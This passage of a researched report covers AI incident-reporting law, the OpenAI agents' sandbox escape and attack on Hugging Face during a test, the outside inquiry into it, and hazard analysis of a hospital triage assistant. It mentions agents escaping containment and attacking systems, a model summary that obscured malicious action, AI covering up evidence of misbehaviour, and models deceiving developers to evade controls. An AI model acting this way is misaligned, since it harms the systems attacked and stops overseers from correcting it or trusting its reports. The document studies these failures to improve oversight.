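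| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Four kinds of critical safety incident | In force since January 2026 |
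| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | As in California | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | As in California | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act, on reporting serious incidents, applies to providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name. A serious incident can be direct or indirect, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, so a rating that leads a hospital to neglect a patient could qualify. The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025 (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*).

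The reporting duty in Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it probably has little or nothing to apply to yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. It does not mention Article 73 among the delayed parts, but those parts include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The delayed rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as patient triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

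Even then, many systems will be exempt for a while. If a vendor has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it changes that design significantly. A hospital could therefore buy the triage assistant in 2028 from a vendor with no duty under the AI Act to report the assistant's failures, although medical device rules might still require a report.

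California's reporting duty is already in force, but its threshold is high. Loss of control or theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

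OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Nobody died, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that California's AI law did not require a report. State officials agreed. At a hearing on 10 August, one said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

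Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incident reports California has received. Developers and members of the public file them through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state's public records law does not cover these reports. The first annual summary, with names removed, is due by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. At the August hearing, the committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the transparency law.

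Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that, after amendments in March, New York's law closely follows California's but has a shorter reporting deadline. A shorter deadline would have made little difference in the OpenAI case, even if the attack had counted as a reportable incident. Both deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced it the next day, so it would have met either one. Most of the delay came before OpenAI made that link, and no reporting deadline limits how long a company can take to discover an incident.

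The attack has put pressure on California to tighten its rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, now wants a stronger version. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). A lower reporting threshold would help most if it covered incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not, since those give other companies time to act.

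### What aviation has that AI lacks

The aviation industry learned the value of near-miss reports after a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

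The US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes names before sharing them. NASA does not regulate airlines, so people don't have to report their mistakes to the body that could punish them. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

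A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can demand evidence, and airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash. The board looks for the probable cause and recommends changes, but it does not write the rules that airlines must follow or decide who should pay damages.

AI has parts of this arrangement. California accepts confidential reports, but its law is aimed at critical incidents, not near misses. The law protects certain employees from employer retaliation if they report serious dangers, which is different from protecting someone who admits a mistake. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who has accidentally given an agent too much access still has good reason to fix the problem without reporting it.

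People investigating AI incidents have no standard equivalent of a flight recorder, so they have to piece together whatever logs each company has kept. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could also cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

The EU's AI Office comes closest to having an accident investigator's powers. It mainly supervises AI systems that are built by the same company as the underlying model or included in very large online platforms. For the systems it supervises, it can enter offices in the EU, copy records, question staff, appoint outside experts, and order a company to preserve data and give access to its AI systems. But the office carries out these inspections to find violations of the law, and it can impose fines. Staff who know their answers could cost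 their employer money will probably say less than a pilot who reports to NASA.

Even with all these conditions in place, investigators of AI incidents could not simply copy aviation's methods. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so the results of a long investigation remain useful. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so detailed findings about its behaviour could soon be out of date. Findings about the company's training methods, permissions or response to warnings would probably last longer.

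### The outside inquiry at OpenAI

No public body in the United States has a general duty to investigate AI incidents, so OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, to examine the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at the company. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had been too limited.

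OpenAI shared about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. Redwood Research says the investigators took no payment and did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and it called the data sharing "an excellent precedent". OpenAI could redact the findings, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

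The inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the first warning and OpenAI's discovery of its own role. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them.

The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access. To get through the transcripts in the time available, the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, although agents running on one of those models had taken part in the attack. In one case, the investigators checked a model's summary and found that it did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious.

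Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organisational failures. This is a fair criticism of the inquiry's terms, which allowed the researchers to explain much of what the agents did but not why people at OpenAI let them continue. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. These advisers were also working for OpenAI, whose decisions were in question.

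An invited investigator also depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI chose METR and Redwood, the period and the questions, and it can choose different investigators next time. Nothing suggests that METR or Redwood softened the findings in their 91-page report. An accident board does not depend on an airline's goodwill in this way, because it does not need the airline's invitation to investigate.

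In July, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would examine whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, whether the model might have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause.

Investigators would need to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also have part of the training repeated without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI was closer to the narrower kind. It could not have answered METR's questions about training in six days without the main model.

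Public authorities have been slower to get information. California's attorney general has announced an investigation. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI but had obtained little by September.

### Why companies withhold information

Companies withhold some information to protect privacy and trade secrets. They also have a good security reason to do so, since a full account of an attack can expose a weakness that others have not yet fixed. Illinois partly addresses these concerns in its rules for annual safety audits, which start in 2028. Auditors will see what they need under security restrictions, and the public will get a summary and a redacted report. A similar arrangement could work for incidents.

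Secrecy can also protect a company's reputation. A critic in Winshell's account says companies wanted narrower disclosure because of publicity as well as trade secrets. Removing company names from published reports hides their identities less well in AI than in aviation, because only a few companies build frontier models and readers may guess which one was involved. But a warning that reaches the other developers is useful even if the public never sees it.

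Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company had given the agents. OpenAI did not respond to a question about the omission. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge how far the wording of the task contributed to the attack.

Industry groups and other opponents object to mandatory reporting itself. One critic quoted by Kiowa County Press called California's disclosure and reporting requirements vague and said they would create "a new layer of operational burdens". A first report seems like a small burden, since California asks for only four items. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, and a clearer threshold for reporting would help both companies and regulators, but the state can set one without making reports voluntary. Under voluntary reporting, a company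 that discloses a failure may look less safe than a competitor that says nothing.

Lawsuits can discourage companies from reporting failures frankly, because a report of what went wrong can become evidence against the company that wrote it. In aviation, US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about probable cause out of suits for damages, but lets victims use the underlying facts. The same rule for AI would give companies less reason to fear an investigation, and victims and their families could still find out what happened.

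## How far system design can reduce the difficulty

A report of the bleeding man's case could protect patients at other hospitals, but only after the flaw had hurt someone. It would be better to design the triage assistant so that the flaw never arises, or does little harm if it does. Safety researchers have argued since the 1980s about how much design can achieve.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

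Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, accepted that better regulation, design and training can always prevent some serious accidents, but held that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist" because no amount of effort can make them safe. Part of the argument is that the backups and safety devices engineers add to make a system safer also make it more complex and create new ways for it to fail.

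Other researchers looked for organisations that seemed to contradict this theory. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power grid, and reported on the carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. A carrier replaces almost its whole crew every 40 months or so, yet it launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck with few disasters. The researchers credit constant training and a willingness to let junior people act. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flight operations if they see a serious danger, and nobody is punished for a false alarm.

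In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both sides. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. These systems are loosely coupled, so their safety records don't refute Perrow's theory. Leveson and colleagues think the records support it, and add that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate anyway.

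Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow wrongly treated coupling and complexity as fixed features of an industry, when engineers largely choose them. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He also paid too little attention to safety measures that simplify a system, such as replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one.

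Calling an accident "inevitable" is a poor guide to what design can do, because a small yearly risk makes an accident inevitable only if the system runs forever, and no system does. A system with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year has a 63% chance of at least one in a century. If a better design cuts the yearly chance to 0.01%, the chance over a century falls to about 1%.

Leveson's side claims that engineers can foresee dangerous states and block many of the routes into them, even if they can't foresee every accident. They can also limit the harm from causes they haven't thought of. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every reason a ship might sink.

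AI developers may find the habits of carrier crews hard to copy. Leveson and colleagues note that carriers and air traffic control have changed their technology slowly, and that safety is close to being their main purpose. AI developers get new technology every few months and have to compete with one another. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the original studies also covered only parts of organisations, such as flight operations. Good habits can also be lost quickly. APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, describes how a US submarine crew lost theirs within hours, when a sonar operator and a technician failed to question their commanding officer.

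Rochlin and colleagues would reply that aircraft carriers are not so stable, and that newcomers keep everyone alert by asking why things are done. But a new sailor joins people who have years of experience with the ship, while nobody at a hospital has experience with a new version of its triage model. The hospital could still copy the carriers' rule that lets junior staff stop the work.

### STPA on the triage assistant

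Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on the idea of safety as a control loop. It has four steps, and the triage assistant is simple enough to illustrate all of them.

**Losses and hazards.** Analysts begin with the outcomes they want to avoid. Here the main loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting harm while waiting. They then list the hazards that could lead to it:

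- The model rates a patient using readings that no longer describe the patient's condition.
- A patient who urgently needs care waits without anyone checking on them.

Each hazard implies a constraint that the system must satisfy to avoid it. Every rating must use readings taken since the patient arrived, and nobody may wait more than, say, an hour without a new examination.

**Control structure.** Next, the analysts map who or what controls each part of the process, and what information comes back.

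| Controller | Control action | Feedback it receives | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set staffing and procedures | Waiting times and complaints | How often nurses skip a reading |
| Nurses | Enter readings and re-examine patients rated four or five | The patient's condition on arrival, and the rating | Changes in patients rated one to three |
| Rating model | Rates urgency | The completed form | The age of each reading |
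| Bed system | Sets the patient's place in the queue | The rating | Whether the patient has got worse |

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then consider four ways in which each control action could cause a hazard. These are the results for a nurse's re-examination of a waiting patient.

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody does it | A patient rated two gets worse, and no nurse looks again |
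| Someone does it when it causes a hazard | A nurse leaves a patient in danger to re-examine a stable one |
| It comes too early or too late | The nurse arrives after the patient has collapsed |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The nurse takes one normal reading and leaves, though the pressure is falling |

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. A nurse might not check a patient again because an old blood pressure reading produced a low rating, as it did for the bleeding man. The same thing can happen when every reading is current. Suppose a woman arrives with mild stomach pain, the nurse measures everything, and the model correctly rates her two. An hour later her appendix bursts while she is still near the back of the queue.

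Testing each component separately would miss this hazard. The form passed on accurate readings, the model's rating was right at the time, and the bed system followed that rating. The danger arises because the rating stays the same while the patient's condition changes. The nurses may believe the bed system updates the queue, while its designers believed nurses would report any change. Leveson and colleagues describe this as a common pattern in which two decision makers each think the other is handling something.

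The hospital could satisfy the constraint by re-examining everyone who has waited an hour. If 1,200 of its 2,000 monthly patients wait that long, and each needs one three-minute check, the checks would take 60 hours a month, or two hours a day. That is much more than the five hours needed to measure the missing blood pressures. But the bleeding man would have had a second look two hours before he collapsed, even if nobody had discovered what the form was doing.

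This example is easy because we already know about the form. It is harder to tell whether analysts who use STPA find hazards that other people miss.

### What the 2025 studies found

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Mylius mapped the people, models and software involved, focused on one of 18 hazards, and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes.

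The analysis found technical, human and organisational causes that the sketch had not spelled out. For example, security staff might lack the authority to enforce a shutdown if research leaders resisted. Finding this on paper is useful, but the sketch was never meant to be complete, and no second team examined it with a different method. The study therefore shows that STPA can find such causes, but not that it finds more than other systematic methods would. Mylius does not claim that it does, and recommends a trial on a real system.

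The best evidence in Mylius's paper on how much work STPA takes comes from Google. Two engineers there spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good return on less than one person-year of work, although the judgement about the incidents is Google's own and was made with hindsight.

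Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, studied how people might lose control of a system that contains AI. They started with a simple loop in which people control a process with an AI inside it. For each part of the loop, they listed ways the AI could make that part inadequate, and they turned the list into prompts for other analysts. They tried the prompts on an example in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. They expect unsafe timing to be especially hard to prevent, because an AI can act much faster than the people controlling it.

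The loop leaves out AI controllers, interacting agents, hostile people and any detailed treatment of managers or regulators. The triage assistant would not fit, since its rating model and bed system are both AI controllers. Barrett and colleagues plan to extend the work, and say that no method is guaranteed to find every hazard.

They also suggest that STPA could be useful even if nobody can control a very advanced AI system, because trying to draw a control structure might show designers that they should not build it. Leveson's method could then lead to Perrow's conclusion that some systems are too dangerous to exist.

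### When a system passes the analysis

Kroll and colleagues favour STPA but list several open questions about using it on AI. One is whether it suits systems whose behaviour comes from training. A hospital can require its model to rate every case of internal bleeding at four or above, but the model contains no written rule to check against that requirement.

STPA still works on everything around the model. The hourly check and a rule about the age of readings don't depend on knowing how the model reaches its ratings. The method is therefore probably better at limiting the harm from a wrong rating than at predicting when the model will produce one.

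Kroll and colleagues also worry about false assurance. An analysis is valid only for the system as the analysts drew it. If the analysts don't know that the form fills in blank fields, they will draw an arrow from the nurse to the model, label it "current blood pressure" and find nothing wrong. A pass is easier to mistake for proof of safety when the diagram is detailed.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares the Challenger disaster, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and concludes that organisations can comply fully with their safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. Because the paper compares only disasters, its cases can't show how often the same processes prevented one. But they do show that completing a safety process is, by itself, weak evidence of safety.

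Appointing an official critic may not help much either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't sincere or when colleagues saw it as a formality. A critic needs access to information and some influence over the decision.

A more promising remedy is to treat the drawing as a list of assumptions and keep checking them after launch. For example, a short program can test the label "current blood pressure" by counting the ratings that use a reading taken before the patient arrived. In the triage hospital, it would find about three such ratings on the first day. These checks also make the analysis useful to the people who run the system, not only to those who approved it.

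### Staged release

Analysts who have found a hazard still have to choose a design that deals with it. Most of the evidence for the usual designs comes from individual cases, which show how a design can work or fail but not how often it does either.

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small group before everyone else. This works well against fast, obvious failures. Kroll and colleagues recount that in 2024 a faulty update to a popular security program stopped a large fraction of the world's computers and disrupted transport and financial markets. If the update had gone to 1% of those computers first, the company would have seen them crash and could have spared the rest.

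Releasing a system in stages helps less when failures are rare and hard to recognise. Suppose a fully released system would have a million uses a day and fail once in every 100,000 uses, and people notice the pattern only after ten failures. They would notice after one day with a full release, or after 100 days with a release to 1% of users. Ten failures would have happened by then in both cases, so staging would not reduce the harm before detection. It would reduce the harm afterwards, because an average of 0.1 failures would happen each day while the company responds, instead of ten.

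Few companies would wait 100 days. If this one planned a full release after one week with no sign of the problem, it would have about a 50% chance of missing it. A trial with a small group also can't reveal a failure that depends on scale, such as the backlog of confirmation requests from Waymo's taxis. Aircraft carrier crews deal with this by handling single aircraft first and then gradually raising the number on deck. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, Rochlin and colleagues observed visibly higher risks to the crew and equipment.

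As that case suggests, people are tempted to skip stages when money or time is short. Large technology companies partly address this with an error budget, a limit on how unreliable a service may be. A service that may be unavailable 0.1% of the time can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers can delay new features. Leaders can often overrule them, but Kroll and colleagues say that companies deliberately make this difficult and require a written review. The rule works because leaders agree to it before a particular launch is at stake. It also allows some failure, which is acceptable for a video service but much less so for a hospital.

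### Loose coupling and reversible actions

Slack gives people time to correct a mistake, but it usually makes a system slower or more expensive. Managers may overestimate what they gain by going without it. When Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's plans to return to the Moon, they found that pushing to develop faster would create extra rework, so the schedule would shorten by less than 2%, and the design would be much less safe. In the simulation, an early emphasis on safety improved both the schedule and the budget. However, the study covered only one programme, and it concerned schedules rather than the design of a running system.

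A pause is useful only if the system can pause safely. A sailor who aborts a landing on an aircraft carrier is almost always right, because there is usually little traffic nearby. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Leveson and colleagues conclude that the pilot can't solve this alone, and that the airport has to change its procedures or runways. Similarly, a hospital that lets any nurse suspend the bed system also has to decide in advance how the department will prioritize patients while the system is off.

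Kasneci and Kasneci propose matching an AI agent's freedom to the risk of its actions. The agent could take low-risk actions alone, but would need a person's confirmation for medium-risk actions and independent verification for high-risk ones. Software outside the model would enforce these permissions, so a mistaken or manipulated model could not approve its own actions.

Keeping permissions outside the model is sensible, but the confirmations are weak, since few of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Making actions reversible may work better. Suppose an agent can't delete files and can only move them to a folder that empties after 30 days. People can then undo any mistaken removal they notice within that time, and nobody has to approve each one in advance. A leaked secret or a missed diagnosis can't be undone this way.

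### Layers of defence

Kroll and colleagues argue that a single cause can create a weakness in every safeguard. They therefore object to the Swiss cheese model that engineers often use, because it treats weaknesses as random. The model pictures each safeguard as a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

Leveson and colleagues conclude that duplication protects against random breakdowns in loosely coupled systems, but not against errors in the design. The joint that failed on the space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals. The first seal's failure led the second to fail, and faith in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

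Evidence from AI fits this. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers added almost nothing to auto mode's classifier because they caught almost none of the commands it missed.

In the triage hospital, old readings endanger 24 patients a year. An hourly re-examination doesn't rely on the form, and if it caught 80% of these cases, it would cut the number to about five. A form that rejects old readings would protect all 24 at the lowest cost, but it wouldn't help the woman with appendicitis. The hospital should therefore fix the form and keep the hourly check to catch other problems.

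### Can AI weaken the correction of errors?

All these designs rely on an organisation that can still recognise a mistake. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that AI can erode this ability. They use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence justifies. Each satisfactory answer makes people rely on the system a little more, and serious failures are too rare to correct this.

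Errors can also get into the records that people use to check for errors. An AI system may save a mistaken conclusion in its memory and later retrieve it as if it were fact. For example, if the triage hospital judged a new version of the model against past ratings, a version that repeated the old mistakes would score well.

Their paper is a perspective piece and contains no measurements of this. The closest evidence is about individuals. Doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study found fewer adenomas without AI after they had got used to it, and Anthropic's testers became less careful over a session. An institution could compensate by changing its procedures. AI can also make institutions better at finding errors. Hugging Face, for example, used a model to analyse an attack in hours instead of days. AI probably makes organisations better at searching their records but worse at judging a case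 without its help, and it's unclear which effect is larger.

An organisation can protect some of that judgement. Suppose the triage hospital picks 5% of its patients at random and has a second nurse examine and rate them without seeing the assistant's rating. That is 100 patients a month, or about 17 hours of work at ten minutes each. If the work is split among 40 nurses, each gets only two or three cases a month, which is probably too little practice to maintain their skill. But the hospital learns how often nurses and the assistant disagree, which it otherwise has no way to know.

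The sample has only about a 10% chance each month of including one of the two patients in danger, but it would include about five patients whose form contains an old blood pressure reading. A nurse who compared the form with a reading taken minutes earlier could find the flaw in the first month, probably before it had hurt anyone in the sample.
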